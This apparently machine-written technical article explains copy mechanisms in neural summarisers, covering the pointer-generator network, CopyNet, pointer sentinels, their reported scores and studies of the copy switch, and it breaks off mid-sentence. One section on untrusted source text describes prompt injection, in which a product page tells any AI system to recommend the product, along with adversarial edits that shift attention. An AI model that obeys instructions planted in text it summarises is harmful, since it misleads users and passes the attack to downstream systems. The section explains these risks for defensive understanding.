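# Copy mechanisms in neural summarisation and their robustness to untrusted source text

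## What copying means in a neural summariser

A copy mechanism is a part of a text-generating neural network that can output a word by selecting it from the network's input. Researchers added copy mechanisms to translation and summarisation systems in the mid-2010s because those systems kept losing names and figures from the source text. Copying also matters in summarisation because readers of a summary usually have not read the original, so they depend on the system to reproduce details unchanged.

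An extractive summariser assembles its summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive summariser may use wording that the source does not contain. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) explains that taking large chunks of text from the source ensures a baseline of grammar and accuracy, but that paraphrase and generalisation require the freedom to write new words. A copy mechanism lets an abstractive summariser copy individual words from the source, which gives it some of the reliability of extraction.

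### Encoder, decoder and attention

The networks that first made abstractive summarisation practical have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time and produces a vector for each token, a list of numbers representing it in context. The decoder generates the summary, also one token at a time. At each step it takes the token it has just generated, updates its own vector, and computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, the decoder receives the previous token of a human-written summary instead of its own, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the next token of that summary more probable.

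The earliest models of this type passed only a single vector from encoder to decoder. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, notes as a weakness that this vector has the same size whether the source has one word or a hundred. Attention removes this bottleneck by keeping the vectors of all the source words and letting the decoder use them at every step. The network first computes a score for each source word from that word's vector and the decoder's current one. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For three source words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder multiplies each source vector by its weight, adds the results, and uses the sum in choosing the next word.

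*Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) uses a football report as an example. The report tells how France reached the World Cup quarter-finals "with a thrilling 4-3 win over Argentina", and the desired summary begins "France beat Argentina 4-3". The report never uses the word "beat", so to write it the decoder needs to put its attention weight on the phrase about the thrilling win. Attention also helps the decoder write "4-3", but the score, unlike "beat", has to match the source exactly.

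Softmax weights always add up to 1, so they can be used as probabilities. If a source word has a weight of 0.67, the network can treat 0.67 as the probability that this is the word to copy. The probabilities for all the source words form the copy distribution.

### The fixed vocabulary, and why names defeat it

Without copying, the decoder can choose only from a list of words that its designers fixed before training. The probabilities it gives to these words form the generation distribution. A word missing from the list is called an out-of-vocabulary word. See and colleagues used a list of 50,000 words, but *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) reports 343,516 distinct words in a collection of CNN articles and 563,663 in one from the Daily Mail. Most of the words left off the list must be rare. Names and numbers tend to be rare because new people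 enter the news every day and nobody can list every possible score or sum of money in advance.

See and colleagues give the example of a news article about Muhammadu Buhari, then newly elected as president of Nigeria. Without a copy mechanism, their network began its summary with two placeholders for unknown words instead of his name. It then wrote that his administration was confident of destabilising the country's economy, when in the article it was confident of thwarting criminals. Tripling the vocabulary to 150,000 words increased training time from under five days to almost nine, and the summaries scored slightly worse. Adding a word to the vocabulary is of little use if it appears only a few times in the training data.

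The crudest remedy is to replace each placeholder in the decoder's output with the source word that has the highest attention weight. Neubig describes this trick for translation, where it at least shows the user which words the system has left untranslated. But it works only when the decoder outputs a placeholder, so it can't correct a name that the decoder has replaced with a more common one.

A copy mechanism proper makes copying one of the decoder's regular options. At every step, the network computes a copy distribution and a generation distribution, along with a copy switch, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each. Shi and colleagues distinguish hard switches, which choose one distribution for each word, from soft switches, which blend the two. Under a soft switch, a word that is in both the source and the vocabulary receives probability from both distributions. *A Survey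 of Natural Language Generation* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) still lists copying among the field's general methods, next to attention and the Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models.

### Searching, measuring and scoring

A decoder that always takes the most probable next word can miss the most probable sentence. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best partial summaries (See and colleagues keep four), extending each with every possible next word, and pruning the results back to the same number.

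Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one word has all the probability and three bits when eight words share it equally. Researchers use it to gauge how uncertain a network is at a given step.

Two automatic scores recur in the literature. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a package that counts the words and word sequences a machine summary shares with human-written summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words the two texts share. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed a cheap substitute for human judges of translation. It computes the share of the machine's word sequences that also occur in professional translations and penalises output that is too short. Neither score compares the output with the source text.

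### Two collections of news

Most of the experiments on copying in summaries use one of two collections. CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles from the two outlets with summaries of three or four sentences. XSum, which Narayan and colleagues built from 226,711 BBC articles of 2010 to 2017, pairs each article with a single sentence. Their comparison shows how differently the two treat a system that copies:

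| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| ROUGE-1 for copying the article's opening | 29.2 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| ROUGE-1 for copying the best-matching sentences | 50.4 | 55.1 | 29.8 |

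Copying scores well on CNN/Daily Mail. See and colleagues took the first three sentences of each article as its summary and got a ROUGE-1 score of 40.34, higher than that of any abstractive system in their comparison. The same approach does badly on XSum, where a system has to generate its own wording.

The reference summaries in XSum are the introductory sentences that BBC journalists wrote for their articles. Narayan and colleagues separated these sentences from the rest of the text, which often doesn't repeat a first name or date given in the introduction. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators check 500 of these sentences against their articles, and 76.9% contained something that the article did not support. A network trained on XSum therefore learns from many examples that a summary may add information, which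 affects conclusions drawn from the dataset.

### Faithful and still wrong

Suppose a local news site reports that a bridge has closed after inspectors found cracks in it, when in fact nobody inspected the bridge and it is open. A summariser writes, "The bridge has closed after inspectors found cracks." This summary is faithful because it agrees with its source, but it is factually wrong. Calling the bridge open would make the summary accurate, but it would no longer be faithful. Copying can help only with faithfulness, because the copy distribution ranges over the words of the source and holds no information about whether those words are true.

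Copying words from an article does not guarantee a faithful summary. Maynez and colleagues call any unsupported stretch of a summary a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that the article does not contain. Three trained annotators judged the output of four summarisers for the same 500 XSum articles, including the pointer-generator network, the copying model of See and colleagues. It had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination, at 63.3% of summaries, and the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination, at 19.9%. This is weak evidence that copying reduces the first kind of error and increases the second, because the network's extrinsic rate differed significantly only from the 71.5% of a convolutional network without copying, and the intrinsic rates of the four systems did not differ significantly.

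One of its summaries shows such a muddle. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and hopes to appeal to supporters of UKIP, a rival party. The network wrote, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article never mentions the name "Nigel". It does contain "UKIP", "Goldsmith", "mayor" and "London", but the summary combines them into a false claim.

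That sentence had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7, well above the network's average of 30.0 on these articles. Across the whole study, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.197 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for a classifier that estimates whether a summary follows logically from its article. *ROUGE* has nevertheless stayed in use, and *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) still has to argue for comparing a summary with its source document rather than with a reference summary.

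Correcting the names alone does not solve the problem either. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) presents a method that finds names with no basis in the article and replaces them with names from the article. When the method picked the wrong replacement, it turned an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one, and sometimes the article contained no correct name. A copy mechanism can make the same kind of error because it can copy the wrong word from the source.

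Maynez and colleagues also measured factual accuracy, but they told annotators to count a summary as inaccurate if it contradicted the article, which assumes the article is true. That is a sensible shortcut for BBC news, but with the false story about the bridge, annotators would have to count the one factually correct summary as inaccurate.

### Four kinds of untrusted text

Source text is untrusted when the summariser's operator does not control its author. The possible problems with such text fall roughly into four kinds, though a single web page may combine several.

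Accidental noise includes typing mistakes, scanning errors and menu text that a program picks up along with an article. A better copier should help when noise leaves a correct but unfamiliar string in the source, because the network can reproduce a string that is not in its vocabulary. But if the noise is in the string itself, such as a misspelling of Buhari's name, a good copier will reproduce the error.

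When the source text contains a false claim, as in the bridge example, better copying may well do harm. A model that copies well reproduces the claim intact, including the names and figures that make it credible, whereas a model that copies poorly might garble it so badly that nobody believes it.

An adversary may also swap in synonyms, change a few letters or insert a sentence to change the model's summary without changing what people understand from the text. Copying gives some protection when the edit only pushes a word out of the vocabulary, because the model can still copy the word from the source. But copying may also give the adversary another way to influence the summary. In many designs the attention weights are the copy distribution, so anyone who can shift the attention can shift what the model copies.

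The last kind is prompt injection, which is text containing instructions addressed to the model, such as a line in a product page that tells any AI system to recommend the product. A network that can only turn articles into summaries processes the line as more text to copy or leave out. A general-purpose language model may follow the instruction, and skill at copying does not by itself prevent that. Copying can also spread the problem, because an instruction copied into the summary reaches whatever system processes the summary next.

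How far anyone can rely on a copying summariser with untrusted source text depends on whether an outsider can audit the copying and on how the copying fails. An audit is possible only if the copy switch or the copy distribution reliably shows where each word came from. The word "UKIP" in the London summary, for example, appears in the article, but the network may also have had it in its vocabulary, and the printed summary looks the same either way. The type of failure matters because a network that drops a name needs a different remedy from one that attaches the right name to the wrong claim. Neither remedy will stop a network from reproducing, word for word, a sentence that somebody planted in the source.

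## The pointer-generator summariser of 2017

The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues has a soft copy switch, p_gen, which is the weight on generation, so a low p_gen means the network is mostly copying. The network learned to copy from the articles and summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, without labels for which words to copy, and it copied far more than the people who wrote the summaries.

### From attention to the next word

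The encoder and the decoder are both long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text word by word and carry a vector forward from each word to the next. The encoder goes through the article in both directions, so the vector for the i-th word, h_i, reflects the words on either side of it. The decoder has one current vector, s. To decide where to attend, the network gives each source word a score:

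e_i = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s + b)

The matrices W_h and W_s and the vectors v and b are learned during training. The function tanh maps each entry of a vector to a value between −1 and 1, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, a_i.

The network uses these weights twice. The weighted sum of the source vectors is called the context vector, and from this and s the network computes the generation distribution, P_vocab. It also takes the same weights, unchanged, as the copy distribution. That leaves the switch:

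p_gen = σ(w_1 · context + w_2 · s + w_3 · x + b_ptr)

Here x is the vector for the previous word of the summary, and training sets w_1, w_2, w_3 and b_ptr. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a p_gen of 0.5, for example, and a sum of −0.85 gives 0.3. The probability of a word w is then:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (the sum of a_i over every position i where w occurs)

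The first term is zero for an out-of-vocabulary word, and the second is zero for a word that does not appear in the article. Because the attention weights serve as the copy distribution, copying adds only 1,153 parameters to a network that already has 21,499,600.

### One step in numbers

See and colleagues illustrate the network with a football report and the summary "Germany beat Argentina 2-0". Suppose that at one step p_gen is 0.3 and the two distributions have the following invented values. The score "2-0" is out of vocabulary, "germany" occurs twice in the report with attention weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and "beat" does not appear there.

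| Word | P_vocab | Total attention | From generation | From copying | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.35 |
| germany | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.24 |
| beat | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| all other words | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The most probable word is "2-0", which the generation distribution can't produce. If only the more strongly attended occurrence of "germany" counted, that word would get 0.17 instead of 0.24. See and colleagues add up the attention on all occurrences of a word because they noticed that the network often attends to several of them while copying it.

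All the words in the table share the same p_gen, but "2-0" would certainly be copied, "beat" would certainly be generated, and "germany" gets seven-eighths of its probability from copying. Working out where a word came from therefore requires both distributions as well as p_gen.

The training loss at each step is −log P(w), where w is the next word in the human summary. It comes to 1.05 if that word is "2-0" and 2.12 if it is "beat". A small increase in p_gen changes P(w) in proportion to P_vocab(w) minus the total attention on w. Training therefore pushes p_gen up when the generation distribution gives the right word more probability than the copy distribution does, and down when it gives less. For "germany", the generation distribution gives 0.1 and the copy distribution gives 0.3, so training pushes p_gen down. The switch thus learns which of the two distributions is likely to predict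 the next word better.

### Coverage

Nothing in these formulas stops the decoder from going back to a passage it has already used. For an article about the football club Porto, the network wrote the same sentence three times, about a striker who looked perplexed by a warm reception from the fans. See and colleagues dealt with this by adding a coverage vector, which holds a running total for each source word of the attention it has received at all earlier steps. If c_i is the total for word i, the attention score becomes:

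e_i = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s + w_c c_i + b)

This adds another 512 parameters. It had no discernible effect on repetition by itself, so See and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss, equal to the sum of min(a_i, c_i) over all source words. Suppose the first step puts attention of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the words of a three-word article. If the second step repeats those weights, the penalty is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, the highest possible value. If the second step has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. Source words that the summary skips add nothing to the penalty. In translation, the usual coverage penalty also applies to omissions, because a system has to render every word about once.

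Using coverage from the start of training interfered with learning to summarise, so See and colleagues switched it on only at the end, for 3,000 iterations (about two hours). The penalty fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 in that time, and repetition almost disappeared. The new Porto summary has four different sentences, each accurate, but they make little sense together.

The main independent evidence on coverage comes from Boutkan, Ranzijn and colleagues (2019), who trained their own copies of the network for *Point-less*. In one variant, coverage cut the share of repeated word pairs within a summary from 20% to 7%. But coverage also made the network copy more. In the standard version, the share of summary sentences taken whole from the article rose from 17.5% to 20.5%, and the already tiny share of new words halved. This is probably because a decoder moving straight along a source sentence rarely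 attends to the same word twice, so it incurs almost no penalty.

Coverage also tracks which positions in the source the network has attended to, regardless of what the words there mean. If a web page makes the same false claim in two places, the network can therefore copy it from both without attending to any position twice.

### The scores of 2017

The scores that See and colleagues reported are now out of date, but the comparison between the systems is still instructive. The METEOR score in the last column also gives credit for shared word stems, synonyms and paraphrases.

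| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without copying | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 13.20 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 | 16.65 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 18.72 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |

Copying added about five points of ROUGE-1, and coverage added another three. Training took fewer than 230,000 iterations with copying, compared with about 600,000 without it. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary still scored higher than the network with both copying and coverage on every measure, though the ROUGE-L difference is within the margin of error.

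One reason an article's first three sentences outscore the pointer-generator's summaries is that ROUGE rewards safe choices. See and colleagues give "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a good summary of one article that scores zero because it shares no words with the reference summary. That can't be the whole explanation, since the first three sentences outscore the model by the most on METEOR, which allows for different wording. See and colleagues also point out that news articles put the most important information first.

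This fits another of See and colleagues' results. The articles in the collection average 781 tokens, but the network scored significantly higher when given only the first 400 (about 20 sentences) than when given the first 800. Yet their slides for a talk on the network describe the reference summaries as containing information "from throughout the article". Both can be true if the later text holds some useful material but searching through it lowers the network's scores more than that material raises them.

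Because of the cut-off, a sentence that someone plants after the 400th token can't influence the summary, and neither can a correction at the foot of the page. The network also can't copy or generate an unfamiliar name that first appears after the cut-off.

### How much it copied

See and colleagues found that the network copied 35% of its summary sentences whole from the article, compared with 1.3% of sentences in the human-written summaries. Most of the network's other sentences were shortened from article sentences or put together from fragments. Its more novel sentences tended to be match results, perhaps because the training summaries contain many sentences of the form "X beat Y" followed by a score.

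Shortening a sentence can change its meaning even if every word comes from the source. One sentence in an article reports that signing the rugby player Francis Saili is something of a coup for Munster and that head coach Anthony Foley believes he will be a great addition to the team. The network copied the sentence up to Foley's name and ended it there, a small error that made the signing a coup "for munster and head coach anthony foley".

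The average p_gen in these summaries was only 0.17. It was highest at the beginning of sentences, at the joins between fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. See and colleagues conclude that the generator helps even while the network is copying, because it keeps the summary grammatical at those points. An auditor could use a rise in p_gen as a hint about where to compare the summary with the article, since copied words acquire new meanings at joins and cuts.

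It is much harder to tell from the printed summary which words the network copied. For an article about Manchester United, the pointer-generator network wrote "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1 at old trafford on saturday". The network without a copy mechanism wrote the same sentence. It could not copy, so it must have generated every word, including the score.

### Why p_gen fell after training

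During training, the average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to about 0.53. The network seemed to learn to copy first and then to generate about half the time. At test time, the average was 0.17. See and colleagues attributed the difference to the network receiving the human summary word by word during training but not at test time.

The decoder could copy longer runs at test time because it continues from its own words. Suppose the summary so far ends with the first four words of a source sentence. In training, the human summary soon departs from the article, and the decoder has to continue from the human's word. At test time, it continues from the word it has just produced. If it copied that word, the article's next word is a strong candidate, and no human-written word interrupts the copying. The training and test averages also cover different words, since the first is measured on human-written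 sentences and the second on the network's own, so some difference would arise even if the network behaved identically in both settings.

See and colleagues call their explanation likely but did not run an experiment to isolate it. Beam search could also contribute, because it favours long copied runs if these tend to have high probability.

Boutkan and colleagues found nearly the same gap in their own version of the network, with an average p_gen of 0.54 at the end of training and 0.18 at test time. They suspected a further cause, that the network learns to copy early on and this could leave the generator with too little training. To train the generator more, they set p_gen to 1 for a random fifth of the summaries during training, so that the network had to generate every word of those. The average p_gen rose to 0.67 in training but was 0.17 at test time. If the training figure includes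 the summaries with a forced value of 1, those alone would have raised it to about 0.63, so the network's own behaviour may hardly have changed. The experiment therefore counts somewhat against the undertrained generator as a cause, but doesn't rule it out.

A better test would be to let the decoder continue from its own words during part of the training and see whether the gap narrows. Boutkan and colleagues suggested this but did not try it. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) did train a summariser that received its own previous word instead of the human one 25% of the time. They wanted to make the network less dependent on human text, and their results concern summary quality, so the results don't settle what happens to the switch. See and colleagues' explanation remains the most plausible but has not been tested directly.

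### Penalties on copying

Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) confirmed that the network's summaries consist mostly or entirely of copied phrases and sentences. To control the amount of copying without retraining the network, they proposed adding a simple penalty to the beam search that makes it more likely to choose words from the generation distribution.

Boutkan and colleagues object that this corrects the reliance on copying only after the network has learned it, and they put the penalty into training instead. One version adds a small charge for every bit of weight on copying. The other charges mainly for attention to common words, so that the network can still copy names cheaply. The results for the standard network with coverage were:

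| | No penalty | Penalty on all copying | Penalty on copying common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average p_gen at the end of training | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Average p_gen at test time | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Four-word sequences absent from the article | 12.8% | 18.7% | 25.5% |
| Sentences copied whole | 20.5% | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.14 | 37.63 | 36.48 |

The penalties increased the amount of new wording, but the summaries still had far less of it than the human ones, in which 81.9% of four-word sequences are new. The gap between training and test grew from 0.36 to 0.45 with the first penalty and to 0.50 with the second, and repetition increased again. Boutkan and colleagues caution that a system could raise its novelty score by inserting random words. However, the words that their most abstractive version added were mainly verbs such as "says", "beat" and "diagnosed", which suggests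 genuine rephrasing.

Their most awkward finding for an audit is that the network sometimes copied a whole sentence while p_gen was high. They attribute this to the generator spreading its probability over 50,000 words, while the copy distribution covers only about 400. Suppose p_gen is 0.8, the generator's most probable word has a probability of 0.2, and a source word to which the generator gives zero probability has an attention weight of 0.9. The generator's word gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the source word gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the network copies the source word even though generation has 80% of the weight. The generator can also reproduce the article's wording by predicting the words that come next in it. For both reasons, a high p_gen is not evidence that the wording is new.

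### Other ways to build the switch

A year before the pointer-generator, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) presented CopyNet, a network with no separate switch, in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. CopyNet gives every vocabulary word a generation score and every source word a copying score, then puts all the scores through one softmax. If "beat" has a generation score of 2, "2-0" has a copying score of 2, "germany" has a score of 1 for each, and there are no other candidates, their probabilities are about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27. The total weight on copying, 0.5 in this example, is only a by-product of the individual scores.

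CopyNet computes its copying scores separately from its attention weights, so it can attend to one part of the source while copying from another. To help it copy several words in a row, the decoder receives the encoder's vector for the position of the word it just copied, which makes the following source word a strong candidate for the next step. See and colleagues kept the explicit p_gen because it can raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once, and they reused the attention weights because the simpler design worked well enough.

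With a shared softmax, every additional source word adds a term on the copying side, so a long or padded source increases the total weight on copying if the other scores stay the same. A network can learn to give irrelevant words very low scores, but it has to do this for each one. In the pointer-generator, extra text dilutes the attention and can affect p_gen through the context vector, but it does not directly add weight to copying.

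CopyNet's results show most clearly how much copying helps with unfamiliar strings. In one test by Gu and colleagues, networks had to copy two random strings of up to 15 symbols each from the input into the right places in the output. CopyNet got 77.5% of the outputs exactly right, while a network with attention but no copying got 2.6%. In another test, the networks had to answer simple remarks such as introductions. When the names and other details came from the same pool as those in training, CopyNet gave exactly the expected answer in 61.2% of cases and the other network in 44.1%. When the details had not occurred in training, the figures were 50.5% and 13.5%.

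One of CopyNet's summaries of Chinese news items also shows how copying can be harmful. According to the source item, magnesium batteries store more energy than lithium ones, but it is still too early to mass-produce them and replace lithium batteries. In Gu and colleagues' English translation of the summary, a magnesium battery has been developed and "mass production of it will replace lithium batteries". The network reproduced the phrase about mass production and replacement but left out "too early", so the summary means roughly the opposite of the source.

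*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) built the switch into the attention. Its model predicts the next word of a text rather than summarising it, and can copy from the previous 100 words. The model divides its attention among those words and an extra vector, the sentinel, which does not stand for any word. The sentinel's share is the weight on generation. If two earlier words receive 0.5 and 0.2 of the attention and the sentinel receives 0.3, the words have copying probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and the generator has a weight of 0.3.

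The argument for the sentinel design is that the switch should depend on what there is to copy. A decoder's own vector can't hold the identity and position of 100 earlier words, so a switch that relied on it alone could favour copying after the relevant word had dropped out of range. In one example, the model copied "douglas" from 97 words back as the name of a general, four words before it would have become unavailable. The guess was reasonable but wrong, as the general was Noriega. The pointer-generator partly addresses this concern, because the context vector that goes into p_gen is a blend of the source vectors. But its attention weights on the source always sum to 1, even when no source word is suitable, whereas with a sentinel they can all be close to zero.

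The sentinel model had a test perplexity of 70.9 on a standard collection of news text, compared with 80.6 for a similar network without copying. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better. As expected, the gain was largest for rare words. More surprisingly, the model also copied common ones. When it predicted "said" in one sentence, Merity and colleagues found the weight almost evenly divided between copying and generation, so it is unclear where the word came from.

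Paulus and colleagues trained their network with labels that marked when to copy, as in earlier work such as the pointer softmax. Its switch is a sigmoid like p_gen, except that a high value means copying, and the attention weights again serve as the copy distribution. They labelled a summary word as copied if it was out of vocabulary or if a separate program had identified it as part of a name. For each copied word, they directed the attention to a matching word in the article, using the first occurrence for names.

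Paulus and colleagues also changed the training objective. After ordinary training, they had the network write complete summaries and rewarded it for high ROUGE-L scores. On a version of CNN/Daily Mail with names replaced by codes, this network scored 41.16 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.2 for the first three sentences of each article. But human judges rated its summaries only 4.18 out of 10 for readability, down from 6.76 before the change, because they often ended in fragments. A mixture of the two training methods scored 39.87 on ROUGE-1 and 7.04 for readability. To prevent repetition, Paulus and colleagues also barred the network from using the same three-word sequence twice in a summary.

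The labels make this switch easier to interpret than p_gen, but a high value means only that the network predicts a name or an unknown word. The position with the most attention may just be where the name first occurs, not the passage that supports the claim. Ordinary words get no copying label even when the article contains them, including words that a network without copying can easily get wrong. In the experiments of See and colleagues, one article mentioned the "assimilation" of a tennis player into the British ranks, and the network without a copy mechanism turned this into his "maze".

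## What the copy switch reveals when it is recorded and changed

A pointer-generator network computes p_gen, the weight on generation, for every word it outputs. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) recorded and studied these values for the test articles of both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They then raised p_gen by hand to see what the network writes when it has to rely less on copying.

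For CNN/Daily Mail, the study used See and colleagues' released network, which was already trained and included coverage. For XSum, it trained a new network with the same code but left out coverage, because coverage slightly lowered the ROUGE scores and made the invented content worse. For every word of every summary, the study recorded p_gen, the generation distribution and the copy distribution.

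### What p_gen depends on

The average p_gen was 0.204 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.828 on XSum, so the same design put most of its weight on copying when trained on CNN/Daily Mail and on generation when trained on XSum.

See and colleagues remarked that p_gen is highest "at times of uncertainty". Wilber and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of each distribution at every step. They divided each entropy by the maximum for a distribution of that size, because the two distributions cover very different numbers of words. Three bits, for example, is 35% of the maximum for 400 words but 19% for 50,000.

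They also fitted linear models that predict p_gen from features of the summary. The share of variance explained is 0 if a model predicts no better than the overall average and 1 if it predicts every value exactly.

| | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average p_gen | 0.204 | 0.828 |
| Correlation of p_gen with entropy of the generation distribution | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Correlation of p_gen with entropy of the copy distribution | 0.12 | 0.54 |
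| Variance explained by these two entropies | 0.274 | 0.476 |
| Variance explained by part of speech | 0.593 | 0.230 |
| Variance explained by syntax | 0.204 | 0.049 |
| Variance explained by entropies of separate language models | 0.140 | 0.123 |
| Variance explained by all features together | 0.648 | 0.547 |

The negative correlations mean that p_gen tends to be high when the generator is confident about the next word, and the positive ones mean that it tends to be high when the copy distribution is spread out. Both results fit with training, which adjusts the switch to favour whichever distribution gives the right word more probability. But the second relationship is very weak on CNN/Daily Mail, where a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in p_gen.

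Part of speech is much more informative there. p_gen tends to be low for currency signs, interjections, proper nouns and numbers, and high for full stops, commas, colons and words like "where" and "when". This makes sense because names and sums of money usually have no acceptable paraphrase, while punctuation can join or end copied passages.

The two syntactic features come from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases within phrases. They are a word's depth in the tree and the number of steps through the tree from the previous word. The network generated more at large boundaries between phrases and copied more inside deeply nested ones. This supports See and colleagues' observation that p_gen rises at the joins between copied fragments, and suggests that the generator rarely restructures a complicated sentence.

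Adding all the other features to part of speech raises the variance explained only from 0.593 to 0.648, leaving about a third unexplained. Each set of features made a statistically significant difference, but with hundreds of thousands of words, even a tiny effect would be statistically significant.

The network computes p_gen before it chooses the word, so p_gen must reflect a prediction of what kind of word comes next. It falls when the preceding text makes a name likely and rises when the sentence is likely to end. p_gen is therefore closer to a forecast of the type of word than to a record of where the word came from.

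The forecast also works differently in each network. In the XSum network, punctuation did not significantly predict p_gen. That network generated nearly everything and copied mainly at the start of quotations and for words that were probably not in its generator's vocabulary, such as "smiler", the name of a rollercoaster. An auditor who knows what a p_gen of 0.6 usually means in one network can't assume it means the same in another.

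### The full-stop result

Sentence-final punctuation makes up 5% of the tokens in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries but 22.1% of the total p_gen. Its average p_gen is 0.915, compared with about 0.17 for all other tokens. Of all tokens with a p_gen above 0.95, 92.1% are sentence-final punctuation.

The tokens with the highest p_gen in the summaries are almost all full stops, so they reveal little original wording. Wilber and colleagues took every five-token sequence that ended in sentence-final punctuation and looked for it in the article. They found 52% of the network's sequences there, compared with 12% of those from the human summaries. About half the time, then, the network put a full stop after the same four tokens as in the article, even though it gave nearly all the weight to generation rather than copying.

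The other half includes the cuts, where the network ends a sentence earlier than the article does. One article reports that the footballer Raheem Sterling is not ready to sign a new contract "at liverpool", and the network put its full stop after "contract". That cut is harmless, but another might remove a condition or a denial. The value of p_gen is close to 1 in both situations, so a log of p_gen alone doesn't distinguish them. An auditor has to find the same words in the article and check what follows them.

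Wilber and colleagues found that a high p_gen often led the network to generate the next token in a phrase it was already copying. Even with a high p_gen, it seldom wrote something new. Full stops are an extreme case of this pattern.

### Forcing the network to generate

A network that usually copies may still be able to paraphrase. To test this, Wilber and colleagues replaced p_gen in the CNN/Daily Mail network with a higher value:

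p*_gen = p_min + (1 − p_min) × p_gen

Here p_min is the lowest value they allowed for p_gen. With a p_min of 0.5, a p_gen of 0.2 becomes 0.6 and a p_gen of 0.9 becomes 0.95. A p_min of 0 changes nothing, and a p_min of 1 turns copying off. They applied the formula only while the network was writing summaries and did not retrain it.

The article about Sterling says that he is 20 and has managed six goals this season. The summaries changed as follows:

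| p_min | Summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | Three sentences taken from the article, some of them shortened |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | The same first sentence, then one sentence about his six goals, written twice |
| 0.75 | "contract" becomes "deal" and "managed" becomes "scored", but the last sentence gives him three goals |
| 1 | Sterling's name disappears, and an unnamed striker of 19 has four goals in one sentence and three in the next |

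With copying turned off, the summary also opened with an invented fixture, "man utd face manchester city in the premier league on saturday", and ended with an invitation to click for more football news. The generator presumably learned both from the many sports reports in its training data.

Two other articles gave similar results. The first is about the fashion model Bella Hadid, aged 18. At 0.5 and 0.75, the network mostly repeated that she is 18 months younger than her sister. At 1, it described someone aged 33 with a new album, using placeholders for the names. The second article is about a disused speed camera. Its summaries were repetitive but stayed close to the source up to 0.75, while the summary at 1 began with a warning about graphic content.

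Between the extremes of copying everything and inventing things, the network did little paraphrasing beyond replacing single words. Wilber and colleagues conclude that it can recognise where phrases begin and end but doesn't understand meaning well enough to rephrase them faithfully. They base this on a handful of randomly chosen articles and do not count errors across the test set, so the results don't show how quickly the error rate rises with p_min.

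The experiment is also limited as evidence of what the generator could have learned. The generator trained alongside a copy mechanism that handled most of the names and figures, so training put less pressure on it to reproduce them itself. A network trained without copying has to reproduce them from the start, and the one that See and colleagues trained got the score of a Manchester United match right. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when an operator overrides the switch in a finished system. Factual errors had appeared by 0.75, when copying still had a quarter of its usual weight.

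### Choosing sentences with a higher p_gen

The beam-search penalty that Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, proposed is a gentler way to get more generation out of the same released network. It leaves p_gen as the network computed it and lowers the score of any candidate summary whose average p_gen so far is below a target:

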